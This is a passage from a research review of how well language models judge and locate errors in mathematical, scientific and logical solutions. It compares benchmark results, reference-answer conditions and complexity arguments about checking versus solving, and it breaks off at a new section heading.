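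Lucy and colleagues suggest that the models assume the work is correct. In one case, a student drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and the model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. For four of the models, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of flawed work matched what most students who solved the same problem correctly had done. Some of these matches could be coincidences, and about two-thirds of the mistakes need another explanation.

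On questions about errors, some models reported errors that weren't there and others overlooked real ones, even among models from the same developer. Some scored barely better than chance on yes-or-no questions about whether part of an answer was right. Giving the models teachers' descriptions of the images helped, so part of the problem was reading the image. But even with the descriptions, the models did worse on questions about errors than they had done on other kinds of questions without them.

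*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for written solutions, with no drawings to interpret. The dataset contains 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems on topics such as derivatives and conic sections, and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. Experts graded both sets with the same marking scheme. Four models then graded them using the scheme and a reference solution, so they didn't need to solve the problems themselves.

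| Critic | Same grade as the expert, model-written | Same grade as the expert, students' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

The marking scheme is clear enough for people to apply consistently. On 50 of the students' answers, a second person gave exactly the same grade as the first 82% of the time and was never two points off. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on 29% of the students' answers and 13% of the model-written ones.

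A critic can find an error and still deduct the wrong number of points, so these figures are not rates of missed errors. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini's score was furthest from the expert's. In 26, Gemini and the expert differed on how severely to treat an error, typically because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation. Many teachers would do the same, so this may be a difference in marking convention. Another 20 cases are closer to false acceptance, since Gemini was lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The last 18 involved unusual layout or skipped steps.

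It is less clear why students' work is harder to grade. Mao and colleagues found that a small Qwen model predicted the next step much better in a model's flawed reasoning than in a student's, and that rewriting the text in a different style didn't remove the difference in grading. These results fit the idea that models' mistakes are more familiar to critic models than people's mistakes are. This explanation is tentative because the study used only 14 problems from one set of exams.

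### The best scores in 2026

Most of the gap has closed for step-by-step mathematics written by models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares models on ProcessBench, where o1-mini, a small reasoning-trained model from 2024, has the highest average. Its critique F1 is 87.9 across the four problem sets, against 61.9 for GPT-4o. On GSM8K it is 93.2, close to the 95% or more that recent reasoning-trained models reach when solving such problems. The critiquing and solving scores come from different models and problems, so they can't give an exact gap, but they make a large one unlikely.

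Models miss more errors in harder problems. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini accepted 92% of the error-free solutions but identified the step containing the error in only 75% of the flawed ones.

Newer models don't have higher reported scores on ProcessBench. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several in May, and the highest score was 84.4. Small differences between the two papers' scores mean little, since Llama-3.3-70B scores 58.0 in one and 52.6 in the other. Sun and colleagues also had the same models critique 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. The table shows critique F1 with the models' long reasoning switched on.

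| Critic | ProcessBench | Science and logic, average | Deductive logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 45.4 | 39.4 |

All four critics lose at least 20 points outside mathematics. Deductive logic, where the critic must check whether conclusions follow from stated premises, is the worst or nearly the worst category for each of them. Solutions in that category average 21 steps, which gives a critic many places to go wrong. Disputable labels could also account for part of the loss. The three annotators fully agreed on about three-quarters of the deductive solutions, and only after those who disagreed had seen each other's reasons. The comparison also leaves out the critics' own solving scores on these problems, so it shows weak critique in logic but doesn't measure the gap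 between critiquing and solving.

Sun and colleagues also separated errors that critics placed too early from errors they missed, this time with long reasoning switched off. In 42% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the first error the annotators had marked. In another 18%, it missed that error, either approving the whole solution or flagging a later step. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, both figures were 24%. GPT-5.5's main failure was therefore flagging sound steps, unless the annotators had missed real errors in them. It missed 43% of computational errors but only 11% of factual ones, perhaps because checking a calculation takes working that it had no room to write.

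A critic may need to read the later steps of a solution to locate an error correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a *process reward model*, a critic trained to judge individual steps. When it judged each step without seeing the later ones, it located 49% of first errors, flagged the wrong step in 38% of cases and missed the error in 13%. When it could read the rest of the solution, it flagged the wrong step in 16% of cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to detours, where a solution takes a step that looks wrong and later makes good use of it or abandons it.

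The newest models also still struggle to locate errors outside mathematics. In *CatchBench* (2026), critics had to name the decisive mistake in failed runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. GPT-5.5 named it in 45% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in about half. Because every run had failed, the critics only had to find the mistake, not determine whether there was one.

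For difficult mathematics, the most informative recent scores are on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems that average about nine steps each, four of them wrong. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, scored critics on every step instead of only the first error. They used balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps left unflagged. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. When Opus flagged a step it was right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 63% of the wrong steps. It mainly failed by missing errors, the opposite of GPT-5.5's failure on logic and science.

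These errors can take some mathematics to find. One solution stated that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than 1 has an absolute value below 1, and the rest of its argument depended on this. The case k = 2 refutes the claim, since r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2) has the root −2. But a critic has to think of testing it, because the solution supports the claim with a plausible argument that only rules out other roots of absolute value exactly 1.

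Critics seem to overlook many such errors by chance, so a model that misses an error on one reading may find it on another. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of gpt-oss-120b on each solution, had them discuss their findings, and raised balanced F1 from 69 for the best single copy to 82. The gain came almost entirely from catching more of the wrong steps. Separate readings tended to catch different errors, so across the groups of critics they tested, pooling all the flagged steps gave most of the benefit, while requiring a majority to flag the same step made the results much worse.

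## Evidence that models can judge solutions to problems they cannot solve

A critic can reject some solutions without knowing how to solve the problem. For example, the smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy x² − 61y² = 1 are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Finding them takes either a clever method or a very long search, but checking that they satisfy the equation takes only basic arithmetic. If someone miscopies the final 9 of x as a 7, a critic can reject the answer from the last digits alone, because x² then ends in 9 and 61y² ends in 0, so their difference can't be 1.

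A critic can also catch other errors without knowing the idea that solves the problem. It can redo one line of arithmetic, such as the 4 × 4 = 18 in the pen problem. It can refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime by trying n = 40, which gives 41². Or it may notice that a proof assumes n is odd in step 3 but treats n/2 as a whole number in step 8.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of evidence a witness. A witness proves an answer wrong, and a reader can verify it from a short excerpt. But failing to find a witness doesn't prove the answer right. Even substitution has this limit, since it shows that the two numbers above satisfy the equation but not that they are the smallest that do.

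A reliable way to check answers is also, in principle, a way to solve the problem. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that one can propose candidates and test each of them, so the gap between checking and solving is the amount of search required. For the equation above, that could mean trying 226 million values of y. Saying that a model "cannot solve" a problem whose answers it can check therefore means that it can't solve the problem within the number of attempts and the length of text that researchers allow.

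### The complexity argument and its limit

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, give a formal version of the argument. They treat a derivation as a path through a network whose nodes are intermediate conclusions and whose arrows are valid inferences. Solving the problem means finding a path from the premises to the goal. Checking a proposed path v₀, v₁, …, vₖ means confirming by lookup that an arrow joins each node to the next.

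The lookups don't depend on one another, so a circuit can do them all at once. Checking is therefore in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and majority gates. TC⁰ is also roughly the class of problems that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can solve in one pass through its layers.

Finding the path appears to be harder. Even deciding whether one exists is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe NL is larger than TC⁰, but this is unproven, like the conjecture that P and NP differ. The argument also applies only to a single pass through the model's layers. A model that writes a long chain of thought runs through its layers again for every word, so it can search for a path step by step. The argument is therefore weaker for reasoning-trained models.

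A more serious limit is the proof's assumption that every step is a single arrow the critic can look up. Written mathematics is rarely so explicit. If a proof goes from v₃ to v₇ with the word "clearly", the critic has to find the path between them itself, which is the hard task again. Mathematicians may also disagree about how much a proof can leave out. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system whose critic checks draft proofs for critical errors and gaps in justification. According to the paper, minor gaps may not be well defined, because they can also be seen as concise arguments.

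### What the early studies measured

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to answer questions, say whether an answer had a flaw, and describe the flaw. They trained each model on all of these tasks together so that it could use what it learned about answering when critiquing. Their main task was summarizing texts, but they added artificial tasks that a program could grade.

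In one of these, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to include the position of a wrong digit and its correct value. If the model answered that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, a correct critique would be that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. In another, the model had to choose true or false for each of several variables to satisfy a list of conditions, and a critique had to include a condition that the choices violated. Half of the answers in the detection training were wrong, so a model couldn't do well there by approving everything.

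Larger models were better at critiquing their own answers on most tasks, even though those answers were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to explain flaws catching up with their ability to detect them as the models grew. This suggests that even the large models could sometimes tell an answer was flawed without being able to say why.

Two years later, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own solutions. A model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and scored them, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. Their *generation–verification gap* is the accuracy of the remaining solutions minus the accuracy of all of them. For example, if 4 of 10 solutions are right and filtering leaves 3 right and 2 wrong, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points.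 A positive generation–verification gap means that critique helps, whereas a positive solving–critique gap means that critique is worse than solving.

On GSM8K and MATH, small models such as Llama-2 7B solved a fair number of problems, but with nearly every scoring method their accuracy stayed the same or fell. With some methods, models achieved a share of the possible improvement that grew steadily with pre-training compute. Most models gained nothing on tasks beyond their reasoning ability.

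The measure behind that last result can only detect gains on problems that the model solves some of the time, so the result isn't evidence that models can't judge what they can't solve. If all 128 solutions to a problem are wrong, no filter can raise their accuracy, even one that correctly rejects every solution. Song and colleagues showed that larger models can pick out their occasional successes, which is a useful but different ability.

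### Do models judge steps better than they write them?

*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, comes closer to testing this because its problems are hard for the models that critique them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for 80 recent competition problems, and mathematics experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. Each model then critiqued its own proofs. On all but a few problems, the models accurately judged a larger share of the steps than they had written correctly. The paper takes this as a sign that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating one.

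But this is a very low bar, because a critic that accepts every step scores exactly the share that the model wrote correctly. Let *s* be that share, *p* the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and *r* the share of flawed steps that it rejects. Then:

share of steps judged correctly = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*r*

This score is greater than *s* whenever the critic rejects more flawed steps than correct ones. If fewer than half of the steps are correct, even a critic that flags steps at random will score above *s*. For example, one that flags one step in ten scores 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). The comparison therefore shows only that the models beat a critic that accepts every step, which is easy to do on their worst proofs.

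In their work on facts, Davidson and colleagues deal with the problem by subtracting from a critic's score the score it would get by always giving the more common verdict. On Hard2Verify, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct, so that score is 58%. The table shows, in percentages, how several critics did on the proofs of all three models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | All steps judged correctly |
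|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 79 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 | 63 |

GPT-4.1 beats the baseline even though it misses six out of seven flawed steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do much better, though the marking helps them a little, because a step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as flawed. A critic that catches one error can therefore get credit for rejecting all the steps that follow from it. When the critics had to name the first wrong step in a flawed proof, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 26%.

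### Testing critics on problems they failed

A direct test would take problems that a model has failed, show it both right and flawed solutions to each one, and score the two kinds separately. Rejecting flawed solutions isn't enough, as a simple model in Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, makes clear. They imagine a critic that works out its own answer and accepts a candidate only if the two match. Suppose the critic's answer is right with probability *c*, there are *k* possible answers, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Its AUROC for telling right candidates from wrong ones is then:

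½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1))

With four possible answers, a critic that is right 55% of the time has an AUROC of 0.7, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. With open-ended answers, *k* is very large and the formula approaches (1 + *c*)/2. If the critic always gets a problem wrong, *c* is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. It rejects nearly every wrong candidate, because its own wrong answer seldom matches another wrong answer, but it also rejects every right one. Its high rate of rejecting wrong answers is therefore not evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

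Chen and colleagues found that critics did no better than chance on research mathematics, where the critics could solve very little, but gave a usable signal on factual questions and graduate-level science. They don't claim that checking always requires solving, and they accept that their model underestimates critics that can check units, a boundary condition or one step of a supplied proof. They therefore disagree with Marro and colleagues mostly about how often such checks are available.

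Hard2Verify contains the data for a rough direct test of whether a model can judge solutions to problems it cannot solve. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a fully correct proof for only 4 of the 72 problems on which the benchmark includes its work. When it judged all 200 proofs in the benchmark, its reported rates imply that it rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones and accepted 41 of the 42 error-free ones. At most 24 of the flawed proofs can belong to problems that it solved or for which the benchmark has no proof from it. Even if it rejected all 24, it must have rejected at least 69 of the other 134, so it caught at least 51% of the flawed proofs on problems it had failed to solve.

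This is fairly good evidence, with some caveats. Claude Sonnet 4 had one attempt at each problem and the marking was strict, so some solutions marked wrong may have had the right idea but a gap in the argument. The model also usually failed to name the first wrong step. The error-free proofs probably come mostly from the easier problems, and Chen and colleagues show that a critic can score above chance on pooled problems by responding to difficulty alone, without reading the answers. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem would rule this out, but Hard2Verify has at most three proofs per problem.

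The DOP experiment is another rough check. GPT-4 corrected the wrong solutions to 41% of the grade-school problems it had failed to solve. But some of these corrections may just be second attempts that happened to succeed, and the experiment included no error-free solutions.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) separates cases by whether a model could repair a faulty response without help. When it could, a judge model preferred the correct response to the alternative 88% of the time. When the model needed a user's feedback to make the repair, this fell to 72%. The drop supports the paper's claim that a model tends to fail at judging where it fails at improving. But 72% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so some ability to judge remained. However, choosing the better of two responses is easier than rejecting a flawed one with nothing to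 compare it to.

In a study by Marro and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the mathematics questions correctly, yet when it critiqued answers, 95% of its verdicts agreed with those of GPT-5.4, which served as the standard. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, each of the eight models has an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), to within rounding, where *p* is its rate of agreement. This happens only if the model and GPT-5.4 almost never both gave the negative verdict. A critic that always gave the positive verdict could have scored just as well, so the 95% is almost no evidence of whether GPT-3.5 Turbo can tell right from wrong.

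Marro and colleagues also had models judge errors that another model claimed to have found, which is a much narrower task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts ranked the eight models in the same order as the human verdicts did, but rankings can match even when many individual verdicts are wrong. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed in its explanation that an answer had confused two norms of an operator, but still voted for the side defending the answer.

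### When critique leads

A model is more likely to be better at judging solutions than at solving problems when a solution offers something to check besides the final answer. Difficulty alone doesn't give critics an advantage. Zhou and colleagues found that their critics rejected a larger share of correct solutions on harder problems. In 39% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems, the critic had made an error in working out its own reference answer.

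*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tests models as judges of answers that offer little to check. The questions concern research on perovskite solar cells, and some require a median or an extreme value across many papers. No single passage can refute a wrong median. Without a reference answer, Qwen3-14B accepted 46% of the wrong answers and, judging from the reported totals, about 59% of the right ones. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and about 78% of the right ones. Both were only slightly better than chance.

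Critics catch local errors more easily than errors that concern the solution as a whole. This may be one reason a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch. Song and colleagues also found this pattern, with the gain from filtering falling as the solver improved and rising as the critic improved. In Hard2Verify, one of Claude Sonnet 4's proofs divided a problem into cases but left out numbers with an even whole part and a small fractional part. Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight critic, accepted the step. Each line of such a proof can be correct, and to notice a missing case the critic has to work out the full list, which is part of solving the problem.

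Critics also have trouble with steps that a proof asserts without enough support. Seed-OSS-36B accepted another proof that showed a result for a single input and then claimed it in general. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of models that works on open mathematical problems. The system's critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical assertion its cited references did not prove. GPT-5.5 Pro read only the finished proof and partly identified the weak point, but it asked for only minor revisions, whereas the human referees rejected the proof.

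On another problem, which the same system did not solve, a critic that had seen the earlier discussion accepted incomplete drafts seven times, and a fresh critic correctly rejected all seven. But on a third problem, the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. Open problems have no reference solution, so it is hard to tell whether a critic that rejects a proof has found a gap or is too strict.

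## Checking a solution by solving the problem again

A critic without a reference solution can solve the problem itself and compare its final answer with the candidate solution's. If the answers differ, it aligns the steps of the two solutions to find where they diverge. This method draws on models' strength at solving problems, but a good solver is not necessarily a good critic. Even after solving the problem correctly, the critic can make mistakes when comparing the answers or aligning the steps.

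The pen solution ends in $2, while the critic's own answer is $4. This difference shows that the solution contains an error, but not where. Other errors, such as 12 / 3 = 4.5 or 20 − 16 = 2, would also make Ana's change $2. To locate the error, the critic has to compare its own steps with the candidate's, which is easy here because both solutions use the same method. Both find 4 groups, but the critic then gets 16 and the candidate gets 18.

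Now suppose the candidate solution takes another route:

1. $20 buys 5 groups of three pens.
2. 5 × 3 = 18, so $20 buys 18 pens.
3. Ana takes 12 pens, which leaves 6 pens, or 2 groups.
4. Two groups cost $8, so the change is $8.

The solution's plan is sound, and its only mistake is 5 × 3 = 18 in step 2. But the critic's own results were 4 groups, $16 and $4, so the two solutions already differ at step 1, which is correct. The first difference between two solutions shows where one goes wrong only if both use the same method.

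*AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tutoring program that locates errors by matching numbers. It checks whether each of the student's steps contains the result of a possible next step in its stored solutions, and treats the first step without a match as the first error. If it had stored only the critic's solution, it would mark step 1 above as the first error. It would also accept the pen solution that adds pens to dollars, because its three steps contain 4, 16 and 4, the results the program is looking for. Storing more solutions helps with the first problem but not the second.

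Matching steps by meaning works somewhat better than matching their numerical results. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, used an algorithm that finds the best overall alignment of two sequences, with a penalty for leaving a step unmatched. On 30 pairs of solutions that people had aligned by hand, their best version was 61% accurate, compared with 52% for matching numerical results and 44% for random similarity scores.

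They also gave language models a reference solution and asked for a verdict directly. GPT-3.5's F1 for detecting errors rose from 0.52 to 0.97, so it could nearly always tell whether a solution was wrong. Its score for naming the first wrong step rose less, from 0.42 to 0.61.

A critic that solves the problem itself also has a less reliable reference answer. The formula from *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumed that wrong answers rarely match, but a critic may make the same mistake as the model it is checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models check their own and each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and other subjects. Better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models of the same family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. The larger share may be partly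 because a strong solver gets only the harder problems wrong, but that wouldn't explain why the family matters.

Some designers tell critics not to solve the problem again. A prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) limits the critic to trivial local derivations and direct checks, such as substituting a proposed root or confirming that a theorem's conditions hold. These checks work whichever method the solution uses, but the critic has to judge every step on its merits.

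### Critics with a worked solution

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested what happens when the critic doesn't have to solve the problem. They used 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, taken from Daheim and colleagues' dataset, and 2,077 flawed solutions to the harder MATH problems, taken from PRM800K. The paper calls these "student solutions", but GPT-3.5 wrote the GSM8K ones, and teachers then marked the first wrong step in each.

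Six models had to name that step under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the problem and the candidate solution. In the second, they also saw the dataset's reference solution. In the third, the model first used the reference to rewrite the candidate solution, changing only what was wrong, and then saw this corrected version in place of the reference. The correction was meant to provide a solution whose steps line up with the candidate's. In one example, about kitchens on a space station, the reference takes three steps, while the candidate takes six and introduces an unknown *x*. No intermediate results match until the candidate's fourth step. A minimal correction keeps the *x* and the six steps, so it can be compared with the candidate line by line.

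The table shows the percentage of solutions in which each critic named the right step.

| Critic | GSM8K, no reference | GSM8K, reference | GSM8K, corrected | MATH, no reference | MATH, reference | MATH, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
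| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B solved 92% of the grade-school problems, but even when given the full solution, it located the error incorrectly in more than a third of cases. The reference solution raised every critic's score on both sets, except for the Qwen model's score on the grade-school problems, which fell. The corrected version usually helped more. LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, gained almost nothing from the correction. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that it had already learned to use a reference well during training.

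These scores probably understate the critics' ability, because the prompt told them to write only the step number, whereas the same models wrote out their working when solving the problems. The condition with no reference therefore doesn't test a critic that solves the problem again, since the critic had no room to write out a solution. The restriction also makes the benefit of the corrected version hard to interpret. A model has to find the error to rewrite a solution with minimal changes, and the first line it changes shows where the error is. Some of the improvement may come from better alignment and some from the chance to write before answering. Giving the critics the ordinary reference and letting them reason at length would separate the two effects.

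The labels may also limit the scores. With the corrected version, five quite different models scored between 61% and 65% on the grade-school set, so they may have been approaching a common limit. Pairs of teachers agreed well, but not perfectly, on where the first error was.

### Does solving the problem help to locate the error?

Srivatsa and colleagues' data come close to the item-level test that the ProcessBench studies lacked. Every candidate solution is flawed, so a critic can't score higher on easy problems just by accepting more solutions. They measured the link between whether the model solved the problem and whether it located the error using φ, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the two always coincide. Across all models and conditions, φ stayed below 0.2, which they call weak.

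That label covers links of varying strength. φ cannot get near 1 when a model solves nearly every problem but locates only half of the errors, so it helps to convert φ into percentage points. On the MATH problems without a reference, the reported figures imply that all six critics located errors about 3 to 7 points more often when they had solved the problem. On the grade-school problems, the difference ranged from about 4 points less often for Llama 3.1 70B to about 18 points more often for the Qwen model. The link was positive and unlikely to be due to chance (*p* below 0.01) in 11 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

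So solving a problem does seem to help a little with checking a solution to it, though usually by far less than the 34 to 46 points that Zhang, Fu and Jin found when they pooled flawed and error-free solutions. Mistakes in marking the models' answers could have weakened the link further. GPT-4o was marked as solving fewer grade-school problems than Llama 3 70B (77% against 81%) but far more of the MATH problems (76% against 48%), which suggests that some of its correct grade-school answers were marked wrong.

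Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a critic would succeed, using features of the problem, the solution and the error. Whether the model had solved the problem accounted for 1.1% of the classifier's total feature importance. The most important feature was how closely the reference matched the text of the candidate solution before the error, at 17.9%. The error's relative position came second, at 13.1%. This supports the idea that alignment matters more than solving, but the percentages are rough. This kind of importance measure favours features with many possible values over yes-or-no ones, and the classifier's near-perfect fit (an F1 of 0.996) suggests that it had memorized much of its data.

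Solving looks more useful for critiquing when models are compared. On the MATH problems, five of the six models rank almost the same by solving accuracy as by localization without a reference. The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model tuned for mathematics, which was the best solver on that set, at 87%, but one of the worst critics.

The Qwen model is also the only one that did worse on both sets with the corrected version than with the ordinary reference. On the grade-school set, its score fell to 19%, about the level of random choice. Annotators judged only 70% of a small sample of its corrections to be sound, compared with at least 93% for each of the other models. In one case, it copied the wrong step unchanged into its "corrected" solution, though it had done that step correctly when solving the problem by itself. It then derived several contradictory values of *x* and ended at the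 reference answer. Srivatsa and colleagues suspect that the model invents later steps to reach the answer it was given. If so, having the answer made its check worse, because an altered later step could look like the location of the error.

Critics tended to place a misunderstanding of the question much later than it occurred, whereas they placed calculation errors too early about as often as too late. This fits the alignment problem, since a misreading can produce several lines of correct arithmetic before a number appears that obviously differs from the reference.

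### Critics with only the answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave critics the final answer without any working, which isolates the comparison of answers. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Physicists marked most of the 237 solutions, two models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were error-free, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning.

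Eight critics, from Qwen2.5-72B to Claude Fable 5, judged the solutions under several conditions. They received either no reference answer, a proposed answer that might be wrong, or an answer certified as correct. In another condition, they gave a verdict before receiving the certified answer and could then revise it. The table shows averages over the critics, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of error-free solutions accepted.

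| What the critic saw | Balanced accuracy | First wrong step named |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 63.7 | 26.1 |
| Unverified answer | 71.2 | 29.1 |
| Certified answer | 79.6 | 37.9 |
| Certified answer after a first verdict | 78.3 | 41.8 |
| Rule that only compares final answers | 88.8 | 0 |

The last row gives calculated results for a rule that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the certified one. The rule catches all 83 wrong answers, misses the other 24 errors and never flags an error-free solution. The average critic given the certified answer did worse at detection than this rule, which compares only the answers.

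When given the certified answer, even weak critics flagged nearly all the solutions whose errors led to wrong answers. Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of them and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although their balanced accuracies without an answer were 53% and 84%. Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that the certified answer helped critics on the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite an error. A critic that stops checking once the answers match will miss the errors in such solutions.

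Localization improved less than detection, partly because many of the new flags came too late in the solution. Giving critics the certified answer cut the share of errors they missed entirely from 38% to 17%, but the share they placed after the first wrong step rose from 21% to 35%. A critic that works backwards from the wrong conclusion until it finds something to object to would produce this pattern, though the experiment can't show that the critics did this. Making critics commit to a verdict before they saw the answer gave the best localization.

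The localization scores are low partly because it is hard to say where these solutions first go wrong. When the physicists and the debating models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 flawed solutions where both agreed with the final label, the critics located 38% of the errors without an answer and 63% with a certified one. These were probably the clearer errors, but the answer evidently helps critics locate an error as well as detect it.

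In a second experiment, seven of the critics read the same solutions with false answers certified as correct. For 82 flawed solutions, the false answer was the solution's own wrong conclusion. The critics flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a critic had pinpointed the error when given no answer. Critics approved the solution in 2 of these cases after seeing the true answer, and in 98 after seeing the matching false one.

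When the false answer contradicted an error-free solution, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the critic blamed a step inside the argument that the annotators considered sound, rather than the conclusion. False answers also misled stronger critics. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it was given no answer, but only 19% when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's.

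A critic can reasonably trust an answer it has been told is correct, so the drop in flagging is not simply a reasoning failure. But certified answers are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had incorrect or physically defective reference answers, which they corrected or excluded. A critic that solves the problem itself faces a similar risk. If its answer is wrong, it may approve a solution that shares its mistake, or look for an error in one that doesn't. The experiment doesn't show how much critics trust answers they worked out themselves, though the smaller gain from unverified answers suggests they give less weight to doubtful ones.

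Critics don't always defer to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models grading answers to factual questions often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they knew. A critic probably has firmer beliefs about a familiar fact than about the result of a long physics derivation, which may explain the difference.

### References that fit the solution

A critic can use a correct answer to check a solution's conclusion. A worked solution also provides intermediate results, which help the critic locate an error where the two solutions follow the same route. With either kind of reference, the critic still has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. A critic can also rely too heavily on a reference, so Wu and colleagues warn critics in their prompt not to mark a solution wrong just because it differs from the reference, which may itself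 have gaps.

Many proofs have no final answer to compare, so they show the remaining difficulty more clearly. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. When o3 was given only the problem and the proof, its scores differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. Reference solutions reduced the error to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96. For DeepSeek-R1, reference solutions alone reduced the error only from 2.84 to 2.74, while the marking scheme reduced it to 1.30.

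A marking scheme specifies which intermediate results matter and how much each is worth, so part of the alignment is already done for the critic. This test also unfairly favors marking schemes, because the experts had used the same ones. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its scores moved further from the experts'.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) argue in *RefGrader* that a critic that can solve a problem only by another approach cannot fairly judge how much progress an incomplete attempt has made. Their system collects many reference solutions to each problem, groups them by approach, and grades the candidate against the most similar group. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the critic, this alone reduced the average error from 1.76 to 1.58 points out of 7 on one set of olympiad proofs, and from 2.32 to 2.27 on another. When the system also broke the matching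 reference into its main ideas and allotted points to each, the errors fell to 1.26 and 1.49. Averaging repeated grades from the simple critic brought no consistent gain, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more computation.

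## How reading a flawed solution sways the critic

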